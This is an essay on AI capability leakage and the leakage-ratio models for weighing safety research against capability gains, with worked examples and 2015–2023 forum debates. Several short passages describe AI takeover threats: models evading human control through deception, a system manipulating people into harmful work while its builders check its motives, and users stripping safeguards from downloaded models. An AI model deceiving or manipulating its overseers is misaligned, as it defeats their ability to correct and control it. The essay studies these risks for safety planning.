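# How AI capability knowledge leaks, and whether safety research can stay ahead of it

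## What capability knowledge is and what it means for it to leak

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. It uses much the same mathematics and experiments as research on making those systems more powerful, so a result that helps one researcher make a system safe may help another build a dangerous one. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain proposed measuring this problem with the leakage ratio, the amount of capability research a project gives away for each unit of safety research it produces.

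Capability knowledge is anything that helps someone build a more capable AI system. It includes ideas, practical know-how, trained models and proof that something can be done. It leaks when it reaches anyone its producers did not mean to help, such as a rival company, a foreign government or a stranger with a laptop. It can leak through theft, gossip or a published paper.

Concern about harmful knowledge predates modern AI. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Excluding false information makes sense for AI because a follower (a developer that reaches a capability after someone else has shown it) gains from a rival's result only if the result is correct. An honest report of a failed experiment is also true information, and it can save a follower months of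 work.

### Models, weights and compute

The leading AI systems are general-purpose: a single system can write prose, produce computer code and answer questions in chemistry. These systems learn from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Each starts as a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Every connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image recognition, where the early layers of a network come to detect edges and the deeper layers combine edges into faces. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, and the network with its finished weights is the model.

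Compute means both the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model and the chips that supply it. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch now requires spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, data and specialised staff. But the finished weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and machines big enough to run it has the model.

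*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) divides the inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, as is common. Compute is the easiest for governments to police, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, and few companies make the chips, whereas an algorithm can be sent in an email. This difference is becoming more important. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training and from letting the model do more calculation before it answers, and less from making models larger. A developer that is behind may be able to apply such a technique to a model it already has, without paying for a new one.

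Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer puts the weights online, and anyone can download, run and modify them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't enforce it by shutting off a copy someone has already downloaded.

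### Four things that can leave a laboratory

A hypothetical case shows why it matters which piece of knowledge leaks. A laboratory called Alder wants a model that can find the flaws in any large computer program. The project takes thirty months. Alder spends the first six on small trials and debate, because nobody knows whether such a model is possible and the directors will not pay for a full attempt. It then tries four approaches for three months each, and only the last one works. Alder needs nine more months to get that approach running at full scale, as its engineers deal with crashed training runs, bad data and settings they can find only by trial. The final training run takes three months. A rival called Birch has equally good staff and as many chips but has not started.

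| What reaches Birch from Alder | What Birch can skip | Time Birch still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 30 months |
| The news that it worked | The months of doubt | 24 months |
| The idea behind it | The three dead ends as well | 15 months |
| The know-how to carry it out | Everything except the final training run | 3 months |
| The trained model | The training run too | The length of a download |

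News seems the least important of these, and it is the hardest to keep secret, since any public product reveals it. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try to replicate it and succeed. He also described an attention hazard. An adversary faces a vast number of possible avenues, and anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search, even if every relevant fact is already in print. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable.

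The idea is a general account of the approach, without the details. Bostrom thought that an idea may be all the guidance "a suitably prepared developer requires", and the developer's preparation matters a great deal. Birch has the engineers to work out the rest from Alder's idea, but a group without them would be unable to make progress with it.

People can write down some know-how, such as code and settings. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. The closest category in Bostrom's scheme is the template hazard, which includes the processes and organisational structures that give one firm an edge and that a competitor might imitate.

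The trained model corresponds to Bostrom's data hazard. His examples were the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The blueprint comparison understates the hazard, because someone who steals a blueprint still has to build the bomb, whereas the weights are already the finished product. But Birch would learn little from Alder's weights about how to train the next model, while know-how would keep helping Birch for years.

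The order in the table also depends on who receives the leak. Suppose a third group, Cedar, consists of five people with no data centre. Alder's news, idea and know-how are worth almost nothing to Cedar because it cannot pay for the final training run, but the weights would give it the capability without that run. A leak is best measured by how much sooner a particular follower reaches the capability because of it, which excludes any time the follower was about to save by its own efforts. If Birch had been two months from finding the approach itself, the leaked idea would have gained it two months, not nine.

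### Leakage, publication and proliferation

Researchers publish on purpose, and doing so may or may not cause a leak. Nothing leaks when AI researchers post a faster training method online, because they mean to help anyone who reads it. But if safety researchers publish a study of how models reason, hoping that other safety researchers will use it, and a developer learns from it how to make models reason better, capability knowledge has leaked, even though nobody stole anything or broke a promise. This is probably the usual kind of leak in a field with strong habits of openness. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, describes the open sharing of software as routine and expected. The exceptions it examines, such as the gradual release of the language model GPT-2, were experiments by researchers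 who had begun to worry about the risks.

Proliferation is the spread of the ability to build or run a dangerous system to more actors. Leaks can contribute to it, but a leak to someone without chips may not give them that ability, and proliferation can also happen without a leak. A company may release its weights deliberately, several groups may make the same discovery independently, or building such systems may become cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years if the trends of the time continued. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses a more neutral word, diffusion, for the spread of models, code, data sets and algorithmic insights among actors by any route, welcome or unwelcome.

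### Losing control and misuse

The case for worrying about leaks rests on what followers might do with what they learn. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists abilities that would make a model a severe risk to public safety. The list includes abilities as different as letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons and evading human control through deception.

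A model that can help make weapons creates a risk of misuse, in which the system does what a malicious or reckless user asks. A deceptive model creates a risk of loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. Most 2026 models came out after that judgement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) say they think loss of control is the default outcome if developers soon build systems that substantially surpass humans, with human extinction the likely result.

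The risk of misuse depends most on how many people have a working system. Better control over the model doesn't remove that risk, because an obedient model will help a poisoner as readily as anyone else. Few would-be poisoners could train a leading model themselves, so leaked weights are the most worrying kind of leak. Much of the protection also has to come from outside the laboratory, from people who patch software, strengthen critical infrastructure and prepare institutions to respond to new threats.

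A single builder is enough to cause a loss of control. The leaks that matter most for this risk are ideas and know-how that reach well-funded followers, who can use them to build something more capable than any existing system before anyone has worked out how to control it. Copies of an existing model add less to the risk, provided that its original builders really could control it. Ideally, every builder would know how to control a system, unless that knowledge also made their systems more capable.

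Barnett and Scher's ratings of possible futures show the difference between misuse and loss of control. They rate a centralised American government project with limited proliferation as low risk for misuse and high risk for loss of control, and a world of lightly regulated private companies as high risk for both. The ratings are the two researchers' own assessments, but the reasoning is sound enough, because a project that never leaks can still build a system it cannot control. The two dangers do overlap. Barnett and Scher count careless accidents as misuse, and a small group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and leaves it running could cause either kind of harm, or both.

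### From insight to system

Research produces an insight, the insight leaks, and a follower uses it to build a system. Protective work may or may not be ready by then. This work means control methods for systems that might escape their builders, and defences in society at large for systems that people might misuse. The process can stop at any step. For example, the insight may not leak, or the follower may lack the compute to build the system.

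Suppose Alder handles its own model responsibly and the protective work needs another twenty months. If nothing leaks, Birch takes thirty months to build its system, and the protection is ready ten months before it. If the idea leaks, Birch takes fifteen months, and the protection comes five months late. But suppose the idea leaked through a safety paper that also cut the remaining protective work from twenty months to twelve. The world is still safe, but the protection is ready only three months before Birch's system, instead of the ten months if Alder had published nothing. If the paper had saved five months of protective work instead of eight, there would be no margin left.

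In late 2025 the leading open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This lag may depend on how far ahead the leader is. Writing about military technology, Bostrom suggested, without data, that leakage might speed up as the gap widens, and that a country might be able to keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. In that case, if a leader at that limit sped up, both sides would reach more destructive weapons sooner, and its lead would not grow.

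### What openness is good for

None of this makes secrecy the right policy in general. Bengio and colleagues say open-weight models have significant research and commercial benefits, especially for those with fewer resources. A university that can't afford to train a leading model can download one, look inside it for faults and test ways of making it safer, all without the developer's permission. Kembery adds that people can run small models on their own devices, which keeps private data off other companies' servers and may make the models easier to audit. Secrecy also directly hinders safety. Bengio and colleagues list developers' incentives to keep important information to themselves among the obstacles to managing AI's risks.

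However, nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, and can run it without monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes a tiered approach, in which the degree of openness depends on how safe a model has proved to be and on the risk in context, rather than on ideology or precedent. This is sensible, but it requires someone to estimate, before the release, how much the weights would help people who would misuse them and how soon those people would have gained the same capabilities without them.

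## The leakage ratio and the model behind it

Gooen and Shovelain posted their two models on LessWrong, an online forum. Safety research corresponds to what they called friendly AI research, where a friendly AI is a system with values that people would favour. Capability research corresponds to their general AI research, where an artificial general intelligence is a system that can do every intellectual task a human can. They thought the first general AI would probably be unfriendly unless someone had already worked out how to make a friendly one. Safety researchers therefore had to produce a lot quickly, without giving away so much capability research that someone else built a dangerous system first.

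### A test for a single project

Suppose that someone will be able to build a dangerous AI once the world has done a further amount of capability research, G_rem. Suppose also that people will know how to build a safe one after a further amount of safety research, F_rem. The required ratio, R, is the safety research still needed divided by the capability research still needed:

R = F_rem / G_rem

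Gooen and Shovelain called R the friendliness ratio. They believed it was well above 1, because people were much further from understanding how to make AI friendly than how to make it at all. They took this view from earlier writing in the field, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and did not try to measure R.

In their main example, the world still needs 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capability research, so R is 10. On their test, a project does more good than harm if its leakage ratio, the units of capability research it gives away per unit of safety research, is below 1/R, which here is 0.1. They applied the test to three imaginary projects. The last two columns of the table extend the example to a case where each project gives away ten units of capability research.

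| Project | Leakage ratio | Safety research produced | Required ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a rat | 0.17 | 60 units | 10.21 |
| Mathematics paper | 0.09 | 110 units | 9.95 |
| Technical advocacy for friendly AI | 0.07 | 140 units | 9.79 |

A project passes if it completes a larger share of the remaining safety work than of the remaining capability work. The rat simulation produces real safety research but fails, because it completes 3% of the remaining safety work and 5% of the remaining capability work. As a result, the safety research everyone else has to do for each unit of capability research rises from 10 units to 10.21. The mathematics paper passes because it completes 5.5% of the safety work for the same 5% of the capability work.

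The required ratio of safety to capability research can be very high. If dangerous AI were 20 units away instead of 200, R would be 100, and a project that produced 20 units of safety research for each unit of capability research would make matters worse. A later post, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, also argues that safety techniques vary in how much they shorten the time to powerful AI and how much they improve the chance of a good outcome, and that nobody should reduce this to a yes or a no. Gooen and Shovelain's test adds a threshold, which depends on how much safety and capability research is left.

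They introduced the comparison with the global figure as a "naive answer" to whether a project helps. A rival test that uses the current ratio instead of the required one can give the opposite verdict. Passing is also weak evidence about the final outcome. The mathematics paper lowers the required ratio from 10 to 9.95, but the rest of the world will still fall far short if it does only half a unit of safety research for each unit of capability research.

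### A venture that has to finish first

The second model brings in time. It concerns a group, which Gooen and Shovelain call a venture, that takes on the job of making sure safety research finishes before dangerous AI arrives. Four yearly rates matter:

- F'i is the safety research that the venture produces per year.
- G'i is the capability research that the venture leaks per year.
- F'e is the safety research that everyone else produces per year.
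- G'e is the capability research that everyone else produces per year.

If these rates hold steady, the time each kind of research needs is the amount remaining divided by the total yearly rate:

Years until safety research is complete = F_rem / (F'i + F'e)

Years until someone can build dangerous AI = G_rem / (G'i + G'e)

The venture succeeds if safety research takes less time:

F_rem / (F'i + F'e) < G_rem / (G'i + G'e)

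All the quantities are positive, so multiplying both sides by the two denominators and then dividing by G_rem gives:

F'i + F'e > R × (G'i + G'e)

Moving the outsiders' safety research to the other side leaves the condition that the venture has to meet:

F'i > R × G'i + R × G'e − F'e

The venture must therefore produce R more units of safety research for each unit of capability research it leaks. Even if it leaks nothing, it must produce at least R × G'e − F'e, the rest of the right-hand side. This is the safety research needed to offset all of outsiders' capability research, minus the safety research outsiders do themselves.

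If R is again 10, and outsiders produce 10 units of capability research and 5 units of safety research a year, the floor is 10 × 10 − 5, or 95 units a year. At exactly that rate, both kinds of research finish in twenty years, so the venture needs to exceed it slightly.

The permitted leakage ratio follows from the same condition. The venture's leakage ratio, L, is G'i divided by F'i. Substituting L × F'i for G'i and solving for L gives:

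L < 1/R − (R × G'e − F'e) / (R × F'i)

The limit from the first model, 1/R, reappears here with a deduction, and the deduction grows as the venture's output shrinks.

| Venture's safety research per year | Years to finish | Capability research by outsiders in that time | Most the venture can leak in total | Limit on its leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 | 18.2 | 182 | 18 | about 0.01 |
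| 145 | 13.3 | 133 | 67 | about 0.034 |
| 195 | 10 | 100 | 100 | about 0.051 |
| 995 | 2 | 20 | 180 | about 0.09 |

In the model, the world is 200 units of capability research away from dangerous AI, and outsiders complete ten of them every year. If a venture needs about eighteen years to finish, outsiders will have used 182 units, so it can leak only 18 while doing about 1,900 units of its own safety research. A venture that needs two years can leak 180. The permitted ratio of leaked capability research to safety research approaches 0.1 as a venture becomes more productive, but never reaches it, because outsiders always make some progress before the venture finishes. Below 95 units of safety research a year, the permitted ratio is negative, so the venture fails even if it leaks nothing.

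Gooen and Shovelain's own example used a simpler version that left out safety research done by others. The safety research required each year is then 100 / (1 − 10 × L). A venture with no leaks needs 100 units a year, ten times the world's output of capability research, and one with a leakage ratio of 0.05 needs 200. They called the numbers "a bit depressing". A venture made up entirely of projects like the mathematics paper, with a leakage ratio of 0.09, needs 1,000 units a year, even though every project passes the first test.

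Leaking up to the limit also leaves no margin. A venture producing 195 units a year with no leaks would finish in ten years, ten years before anyone could build dangerous AI. If it leaked all it was allowed, it would still finish in ten years, but dangerous AI would arrive at the same time.

Starting late has much the same effect as working slowly. If outsiders work alone for ten years before the venture starts, the world will still need 1,950 units of safety research but only 100 of capability research. R rises to 19.5, so the limit for a single project falls from 0.1 to about 0.05, and the venture's floor doubles to 190 units a year. After fifteen years the limit is 0.026 and the floor is 380. The mathematics paper would pass today but fail in about two years because the limit will have fallen.

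### What the models assume

Gooen and Shovelain listed five assumptions. The first two are that some amount of capability research is enough for a dangerous AI and some amount of safety research is enough for a safe one. The third is that whichever amount the world reaches first decides which kind of AI it gets. The last two are that research rates stay fairly constant and that research inside the venture does not influence research outside it. Gooen and Shovelain also said that units of safety and capability research were directly comparable, though they did not define the units.

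A fixed threshold suits loss of control better than misuse, where the danger rises gradually as AI systems improve and spread. Even for loss of control, the amount of safety research needed probably depends on the system's design. A system might need 500 more units if engineers can read its reasoning and 2,000 if they cannot. Persuading developers to choose the readable design would then reduce the research needed by 1,500 units, but the models can represent that kind of work only as a change in F_rem.

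Nobody knows where the thresholds are, which changes the advice. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to need 100 or 300 more units of capability research, an average of 200. A venture that produces 105 units of safety research a year finishes in about eighteen years. With no leaks, dangerous AI becomes possible in either ten or thirty years, so the venture has an even chance of finishing first. Based on the average, the table allows it to leak one unit a year. If it leaked five, dangerous AI would become possible in about seven or twenty years, and the venture would still have an even chance. If it leaked seven, dangerous AI would become possible before the venture finished in both cases, so it would be certain to fail. A limit calculated from averages can therefore be too strict at some leak rates and miss a sudden drop in the chance of success at others.

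Shovelain later worked on this problem with Kristoffersson in *State space of x-risk trajectories*, which describes the world as a point on a graph, with its distance from unfriendly AI on one axis and its distance from friendly AI on the other. They then replace the point with a probability distribution that drifts over time, and they allow for sudden jumps because a few discrete insights may account for much of the movement. A reader of the article suggested that funders turn down a project if its ratio is too low or if it has even a 1% chance of causing a very large step towards dangerous AI. The second condition is a good addition because a project with a small chance of revealing a decisive idea may pass the ratio test on average and still be a bad gamble.

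The assumption of constant rates is stronger than it needs to be. If safety and capability research speed up by the same factor at the same time, both finish sooner and the order doesn't change. The order can change if capability research speeds up alone. If outsiders double their capability research after ten years, they reach 200 units in year fifteen, and a venture producing 105 units a year with no leaks finishes three years too late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, arguing that capability research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a model that its author calls highly uncertain. But if outside capability research sped up tenfold while outside safety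 research stayed as it was, the floor in the example would rise from 95 units a year to 995.

The assumption that inside research does not influence outside research is the hardest to defend, since researchers publish to influence others. A leaked method can speed up outsiders' work for years. If it makes their capability research a tenth faster, that adds one unit every year, and the venture has to produce ten more units of safety research a year to compensate. Inside research can also influence outside research through the market. According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, basic safety work can turn weak AI systems that would otherwise be too dangerous to sell into profitable products, and those profits could pay for more capability research. Outside safety research may grow too, but each extra unit of it reduces the amount the venture must produce by only one unit.

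One commenter on the 2015 post called the assumption about which threshold comes first the most controversial of the five, and "hopefully false". If developers had a long time to work with a general AI and correct it, they could finish the safety research after building it. Another commenter replied that the change could be dangerous without being sudden. During the weeks, months or years its builders would need to check its motives, a system might learn to get people to do harmful work for it.

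The model can accommodate this disagreement by moving the deadline for safety research. If developers can still make a general AI safe for five years after building it, the floor in the example for a venture with no leaks falls from 95 units a year to 75. But the original deadline is also too optimistic in one respect, because a developer may not know about a safety method or may not bother to use it. If developers take four years to adopt the finished safety research, the floor rises from 95 to 120.

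The test doesn't require comparable units for safety and capability research. Counting safety research in smaller units would raise the required ratio and lower the leakage ratio, so every project would pass or fail as before. The test does require knowing what share of the remaining work of each kind a project completes, which is hard because it means estimating the size of an unsolved problem. *My simple model for alignment vs capability* instead counts "paths", which are easier to count. A research result is a path if it is good enough to get a name and later researchers either build on it or apply it to a real system. For example, a paper that uses some quirk of neural networks to cut training time is a capability path. Counting paths might give a rough leakage ratio for past research, but it treats a minor trick and a major discovery alike and can't show how many paths remain.

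### The objections of 2015

A commenter called jessicat saw Gooen and Shovelain's problem differently, and viewed safety research as largely a matter of turning the safety problem into a capability problem. If someone found a way to make AI safe that relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, any advance in reinforcement learning would help to build the safe system. Capability research would then no longer be purely harmful. The commenter also expected that finding such a safety method would take less work than building general AI.

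The framework's defenders replied that it already allowed for this. F_rem would be the research needed to find the method, plus any extra capabilities the method required. If F_rem were small, the required ratio would be low and leaks would hardly matter.

jessicat accepted that the framework could work, but divided the problem into two stages, and the result is less comforting than the reply suggests. Some illustrative numbers make the difficulty clear. While researchers are looking for the method, they might need 100 units of safety research against 200 units of capability research for a dangerous AI. R is then 0.5, and a project can leak up to two units of capability research for each unit of safety research. Once they have the method, they must build the capabilities that it calls for. Suppose these need 150 more units, while a dangerous AI needs only 120. R is now 1.25 and the limit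 is 0.8, but nearly all of this work would also help someone build a dangerous system, so its leakage ratio would be close to 1 if the researchers did it in the open.

jessicat thought that the capabilities for a dangerous AI would almost certainly exist before the safe system did, and concluded that researchers should develop them in secret and not leave them lying around for long in too many hands. The authors' side found the idea of such secrets frightening and guessed that they would last twenty years at most, a guess that the history of other technical secrets can help to test. The discussion did produce some agreement on practice: begin with projects that yield a lot of safety research and little that needs hiding. In the model the order of projects makes no difference, because only the totals count. It makes a difference once secrets have a limited life, since a dangerous result produced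 near the end has less time to get out.

jessicat also objected that some research has to happen in sequence. One result depends on another, and beyond a certain point extra researchers add little. The authors' side answered that the units measured how significant research was, and not the effort behind it, and that they preferred to start with a simple model. The post had also suggested that capability research might already be suffering from diminishing returns, in which case a similar amount of safety research would be easier to produce. The answer is adequate for the first model, which only compares amounts. In the second, the venture needs to reach a certain yearly rate, and sequential work limits the rates it can reach.

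The venture that produces 195 units a year should finish in ten years and be able to leak 100 units in total. But suppose 300 of the 2,000 units form a chain, in which each result depends on the one before, and nobody can complete more than 20 of them in a year. The work now takes fifteen years. By then outsiders will have done 150 units of capability research, so the venture can leak only 50, and hiring more people will not raise that figure. If it leaks ten units a year, the limit under the original calculation, dangerous AI arrives five years before the safety research is complete.

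The objection is strongest if safety research is more sequential than capability research. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought that it probably was, and that work on unfriendly AI could more easily be divided among many people working at once. The researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject this claim in an interview cited in a reply to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*.

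Other readers doubted that the mathematics was useful. One said it merely decorated an idea that would fit in a sentence, and complained that the post gave no actual leakage ratio. Another compared it to a video game in which players collect research points, and asked how anyone would measure the two quantities. A defender likened the models to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, some of them unknown. Such a formula can at least help people see what they need to find out. The defender suggested, for example, studying how the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had judged the progress of rival programmes.

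The theory's defenders agreed that it would be much more useful once someone had estimated real leakage ratios. Until then, no one can use it to pass or fail a real project with any confidence. The algebra still gives a few results that hold whatever the numbers are and aren't obvious from the one-sentence version. For example, a slow venture can fail even with perfect secrecy, and a venture can fail even if every one of its projects passes the test.

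### Who has to learn something for it to count

One reader could not see how anyone would understand safe AI without understanding general AI, and thought that the teams most likely to build it should cooperate instead of trying to know as little as possible. The second model is partly compatible with this view, because Gooen and Shovelain counted capability research as leaked only if it reached the group that eventually builds general AI. Under that definition, safety researchers can learn as much about capabilities as they need and share risky results with other safety organisations, provided that the results go no further. The venture could itself be a collection of such organisations. Gooen and Shovelain added that even published results might not spread far if safety and capability researchers read separate literatures.

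The same reasoning applies to capability research by outsiders. The example assumes that whoever builds dangerous AI can use all 10 units that outsiders produce each year. Gooen and Shovelain noted that technology companies do much of the hard work privately. If the leading company produced 6 of the 10 units and learned nothing from the other 4, the venture's floor would fall from 95 units a year to 55. Secrecy between rival companies would then help the venture, as long as none of them needed the others' safety research.

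In practice, nobody knows in advance who will build the system. Suppose a safety organisation shares a dangerous result with ten trusted laboratories, and none of them passes it on. The entire result has leaked if one of the ten builds the system, but none of it has if another laboratory does.

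## Judging whether a single project helps or harms

In 2015, Gooen and Shovelain judged a project against the required ratio of safety to capability research, which depends on how much of each remains to be done. Ryan Carey, in a short proposal that Gooen answered in May 2022, instead used the current ratio, which is the amount of safety research the world is doing divided by the amount of capability research. If the world is doing far less safety research than it needs, a project can fail Gooen and Shovelain's test and pass Carey's.

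In Carey's model, the outcome is good if total safety research exceeds some fixed fraction of total capability research. Nobody knows how much of either the world will need, so a project improves the odds of a good outcome if its ratio of safety to capability research is higher than the world's. Suppose the world has done 3 units of safety research and 97 of capability research. A project that adds one unit of each raises the ratio from 0.031 to 0.041. A project could leak about 32 units of capability research for each unit of safety research before it did harm.

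Carey concluded that a typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about contributing to capabilities and a bit more about contributing enough to safety. He made exceptions for work that could have disproportionate effects. For example, a researcher might fixate on a dangerous, unconventional scheme, such as a self-improving system. Someone studying how soon powerful AI will arrive might work out what drives progress, and so start a trend towards more dangerous research.

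### One project, two verdicts

Carey's limit also follows from the 2015 model's race between two dates. Suppose the whole world does F' units of safety research and G' units of capability research a year, and a project makes a single extra contribution of ΔF units of safety research and ΔG units of capability research. Then:

Years until safety research is complete = F_rem / F' − ΔF / F'

Years until someone can build dangerous AI = G_rem / G' − ΔG / G'

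The project brings the safety date forward by ΔF / F' years and the danger date forward by ΔG / G' years. The gap between them shrinks if the safety date moves further:

ΔF / F' > ΔG / G', or equivalently ΔG / ΔF < G' / F'

The left side of the last inequality is the project's leakage ratio, and the right side is 1 divided by the current ratio. F_rem and G_rem no longer appear, so nobody needs to estimate how much research remains.

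In the usual example, the world produces 5 units of safety research and 10 of capability research a year. A project contributes 20 units of safety research and leaks 10 of capability research.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research still needed | 2,000 units | 1,980 units |
| Capability research still needed | 200 units | 190 units |
| Required ratio | 10 | 10.42 |
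| Years until safety research is complete | 400 | 396 |
| Years until dangerous AI | 20 | 19 |
| Shortfall | 380 years | 377 years |

The project's leakage ratio is 0.5, so it fails the 2015 test, where the limit is 0.1, but passes Carey's, where the limit is 2. The project reduces the shortfall by three years, but safety research still finishes centuries late, and dangerous AI arrives a year sooner. Twenty such projects would each pass Carey's test. Together they would use up all 200 units of capability research and leave 1,600 units of safety research undone, a shortfall of 320 years when someone could first build dangerous AI.

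Gooen replied to Carey that if the average participant does a lot of harm, someone who does only a little harm is still not doing good. Carey's model compares the world with the project to the world without it, and a better-than-average project does improve the world's mix. This answers Gooen's objection only if a better mix makes success more likely, which it doesn't in the example.

### When the race is close

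A single project can change the outcome only if safety research and dangerous AI would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time. Each row of the next table describes a world in which, without the project, both would arrive in year twenty, with capability research running at 10 units a year. In every row, the same project brings dangerous AI forward to year nineteen.

| Why the race is close | Limit on the leakage ratio | Result with the project |
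|---|---|---|
| Safety needs only 100 units, and the world keeps producing 5 a year | 2 | 15 units to spare |
| Safety needs 2,000 units, and the world produces 100 a year from now on | 0.1 | 80 units short |
| Safety needs 2,000 units, and the world produces 5 a year for ten years and then 195 | about 0.05 | 175 units short |

Carey's limit is correct in the top row, where the problem turns out to be easy and current efforts are almost enough. The 2015 limit is correct in the middle row. The two limits are equal whenever research rates are steady and the race is a tie, because the current ratio then equals the required one. Choosing between the tests means deciding whether safety research that finishes just in time is more likely to do so because the problem was easier than it looked or because the world put far more effort into it.

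One respondent to Carey expected the second. The respondent recommended weighing possible futures by how much a researcher's work could change them, as well as by their likelihood. If the world only just succeeds, by turning heavily towards safety near the end, researchers should be more careful about leaks now. The respondent proposed comparing a project with the world's total contributions over the whole period. That is a better standard than today's mix, but it is too lenient for the bottom row, where the twenty-year average is 10 units of safety research for each unit of capability research. The leak removes the final year, when the world would produce 195 units of safety research, and the project replaces only 20 of them.

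Carey's test is still useful as a quick screen. A project that fails it makes the shortfall worse at today's rates, and would do even more harm if safety research later sped up. Passing is much weaker evidence that a project helps because, as another reply noted, a hundred capability researchers might finish before ten thousand safety researchers do.

Both tests also ignore a project's size. A project that produces one unit of safety research and leaks nothing has a perfect leakage ratio. A project that produces 40 units and leaks one has a worse ratio but does much more good, even if each leaked unit cancels 10 units of safety research, as it does under the 2015 test. Its net benefit is then 30 units, compared with one for the smaller project. A researcher choosing between projects should therefore compare their net benefits and use the ratio only to rule out harmful ones.

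### How much safety work costs on average

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by an AI safety company, argued that anyone who speeds up AI for the sake of safety needs overwhelming evidence that it will help. A commenter who appears to be Paul Christiano asked for numbers and offered a simple estimate of the cost of capabilities externalities, the gains in general AI capability that come as a side effect of safety research. It multiplies three quantities:

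- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster) as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
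- C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The guess was 10.

Suppose all safety researchers work for ten months and advance their field by ten months. If A is 10%, they would have advanced capabilities by about one month had they worked on them directly. If B is also 10%, the side effects of their safety work advance capabilities by a tenth of a month, or three days. Multiplied by C, this is as bad as losing one month of safety research, so the harm is 10% of the benefit. If A is 1% instead, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

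C is above 1 because the world also becomes safer in other ways over time, such as when governments and companies adapt to AI. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, bringing AI forward by a month loses a month of all ten. Carey's test treats a year gained on the safety date as equal to a year lost on the danger date, which implicitly sets C at 1. The project in the example gains four years on the safety date and loses one on the danger date, so it would pass for any C below 4 but fail at 10.

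The commenter thought that most corrections would lower the estimate. Capability research might account for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, and the commenter's own figure was nearer 1%. The rest includes chips, experience with products and the training of new staff. Avoiding leaks also holds back safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would lose more than 30% of their results, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

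The commenter identified B as the main disagreement. Many people in the safety community seemed to put it nearer 1, and nearer 10 for good safety work. The estimate is sensitive to this:

| B | Cost as a share of the benefit | Share of capability research that would come from safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1 | 10% to 100% | 1% to 10% |
| 10 | 100% to 1,000% | 9% to 53% |

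The last column assumes that everyone outside safety contributes to capabilities at the average rate. Under that assumption, researchers could measure B by listing the methods that made leading models more capable, tracing which came from safety work, and estimating how much later each of those would have appeared without that work. They could then compare safety researchers' share of the gains with their share of the field. If safety researchers were 10% of the field and accounted for about 1% of the gains, B would be about 0.1. With the same share of the field, a B of 10 would mean they accounted for more than half the gains, which is hard to believe of safety researchers as a whole.

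A high B is easier to believe for a few projects than for the whole field. If a tenth of safety researchers had a B of 10 and the rest had a B of 0.1, the average would be about 1.1. Most projects would then be nearly harmless, and a small number would do almost all the damage. A researcher can't tell from an estimate for the whole field which kind of project they are considering.

People also disagree about the benefit. The same commenter suspected that most people who call a safety project harmful actually doubt that it makes anything safer. In the example, if only 4 of the 20 units of safety research were real, the project would bring the safety date forward by less than ten months and the danger date by a year, so it would fail Carey's test too. But with so little real safety research, the project would be a poor use of time even if it leaked nothing.

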